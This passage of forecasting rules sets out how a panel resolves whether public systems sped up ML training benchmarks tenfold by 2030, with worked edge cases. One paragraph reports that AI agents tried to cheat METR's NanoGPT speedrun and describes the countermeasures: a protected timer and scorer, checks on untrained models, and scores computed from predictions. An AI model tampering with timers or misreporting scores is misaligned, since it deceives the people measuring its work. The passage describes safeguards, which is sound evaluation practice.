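8. Missing runs. If published results don't make the forecast true, the panel pays for runs on the remaining benchmarks by 30 June 2031, using only methods and chips that were public at the deadline. If it can't rent a large enough cluster, it times the system on two smaller ones. Three judges then estimate the chance that a cluster available to customers would have met the tenfold condition. The benchmark counts as a success if at least two of them put that chance at 95% or more.
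9. Verdict. The panel appoints the judges and their substitutes before forecasting opens, and none may have a stake in the outcome. They publish a ruling with reasons by 30 September 2031. If the criteria don't cover a case, the judges choose the reading that best fits the purpose of the forecast, which is to find out how soon the public could get a 2025 result.

The eighth rule is broader than the earlier suite clause, which covered only benchmarks with no qualifying result. Under that clause, if a company had published a sixfold speedup in 2027 and then stopped working on the benchmark, its result would have prevented the panel from checking what was possible in 2030. For a paid run, the panel also puts the timer and the scoring program where the team's code can't change them. METR did this for the NanoGPT speedrun after its agents tried to cheat. METR's program also confirmed that each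 model was untrained when the clock started, and calculated the score from the model's predictions so that an agent couldn't just report a good score.

### Three awkward outcomes

Suppose four benchmarks have passed, two in each field, and nobody has run a fifth at full scale. The fifth benchmark's baseline is 40 minutes, so a system has to finish in four. The panel can rent only 1,024 chips. The best public system takes 20 minutes on 512 chips and 10.4 minutes on 1,024, and the simple formula predicts 3.2 minutes on 4,096. If that prediction were as far off as the one for DeepSeek-V3, the real time would be 5.2 minutes. Careful judges wouldn't be 95% sure of success, so the benchmark fails and the forecast is false. If the formula had predicted 1.5 minutes, an error of the same size would still have left the time well under four, and the judges could reasonably have counted the benchmark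 as a success.

In another case, a team spends three hours turning the training text into a table of common word sequences. It then starts the clock and reaches the target in five minutes, compared with a baseline of 60 minutes. By the team's timing, the speedup factor is 12. Under the criteria, building the table counts as training, so the run took 185 minutes and was slower than the baseline. The same would apply if the team had downloaded a table built by another company, because the 2025 method started without one.

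Finally, a laboratory announces in December 2030 that it has reached the fifth target 15 times faster than the baseline. It releases no code and doesn't sell or rent out the chips it used. The panel pays for a run with the best public method and gets a speedup factor of 8, and the judges see no sign that a larger cluster would help. They rule the forecast false, even if everyone believes the laboratory. That ruling is right for a forecast about public systems, but it would mislead anyone who used it to judge what the leading laboratories can do.
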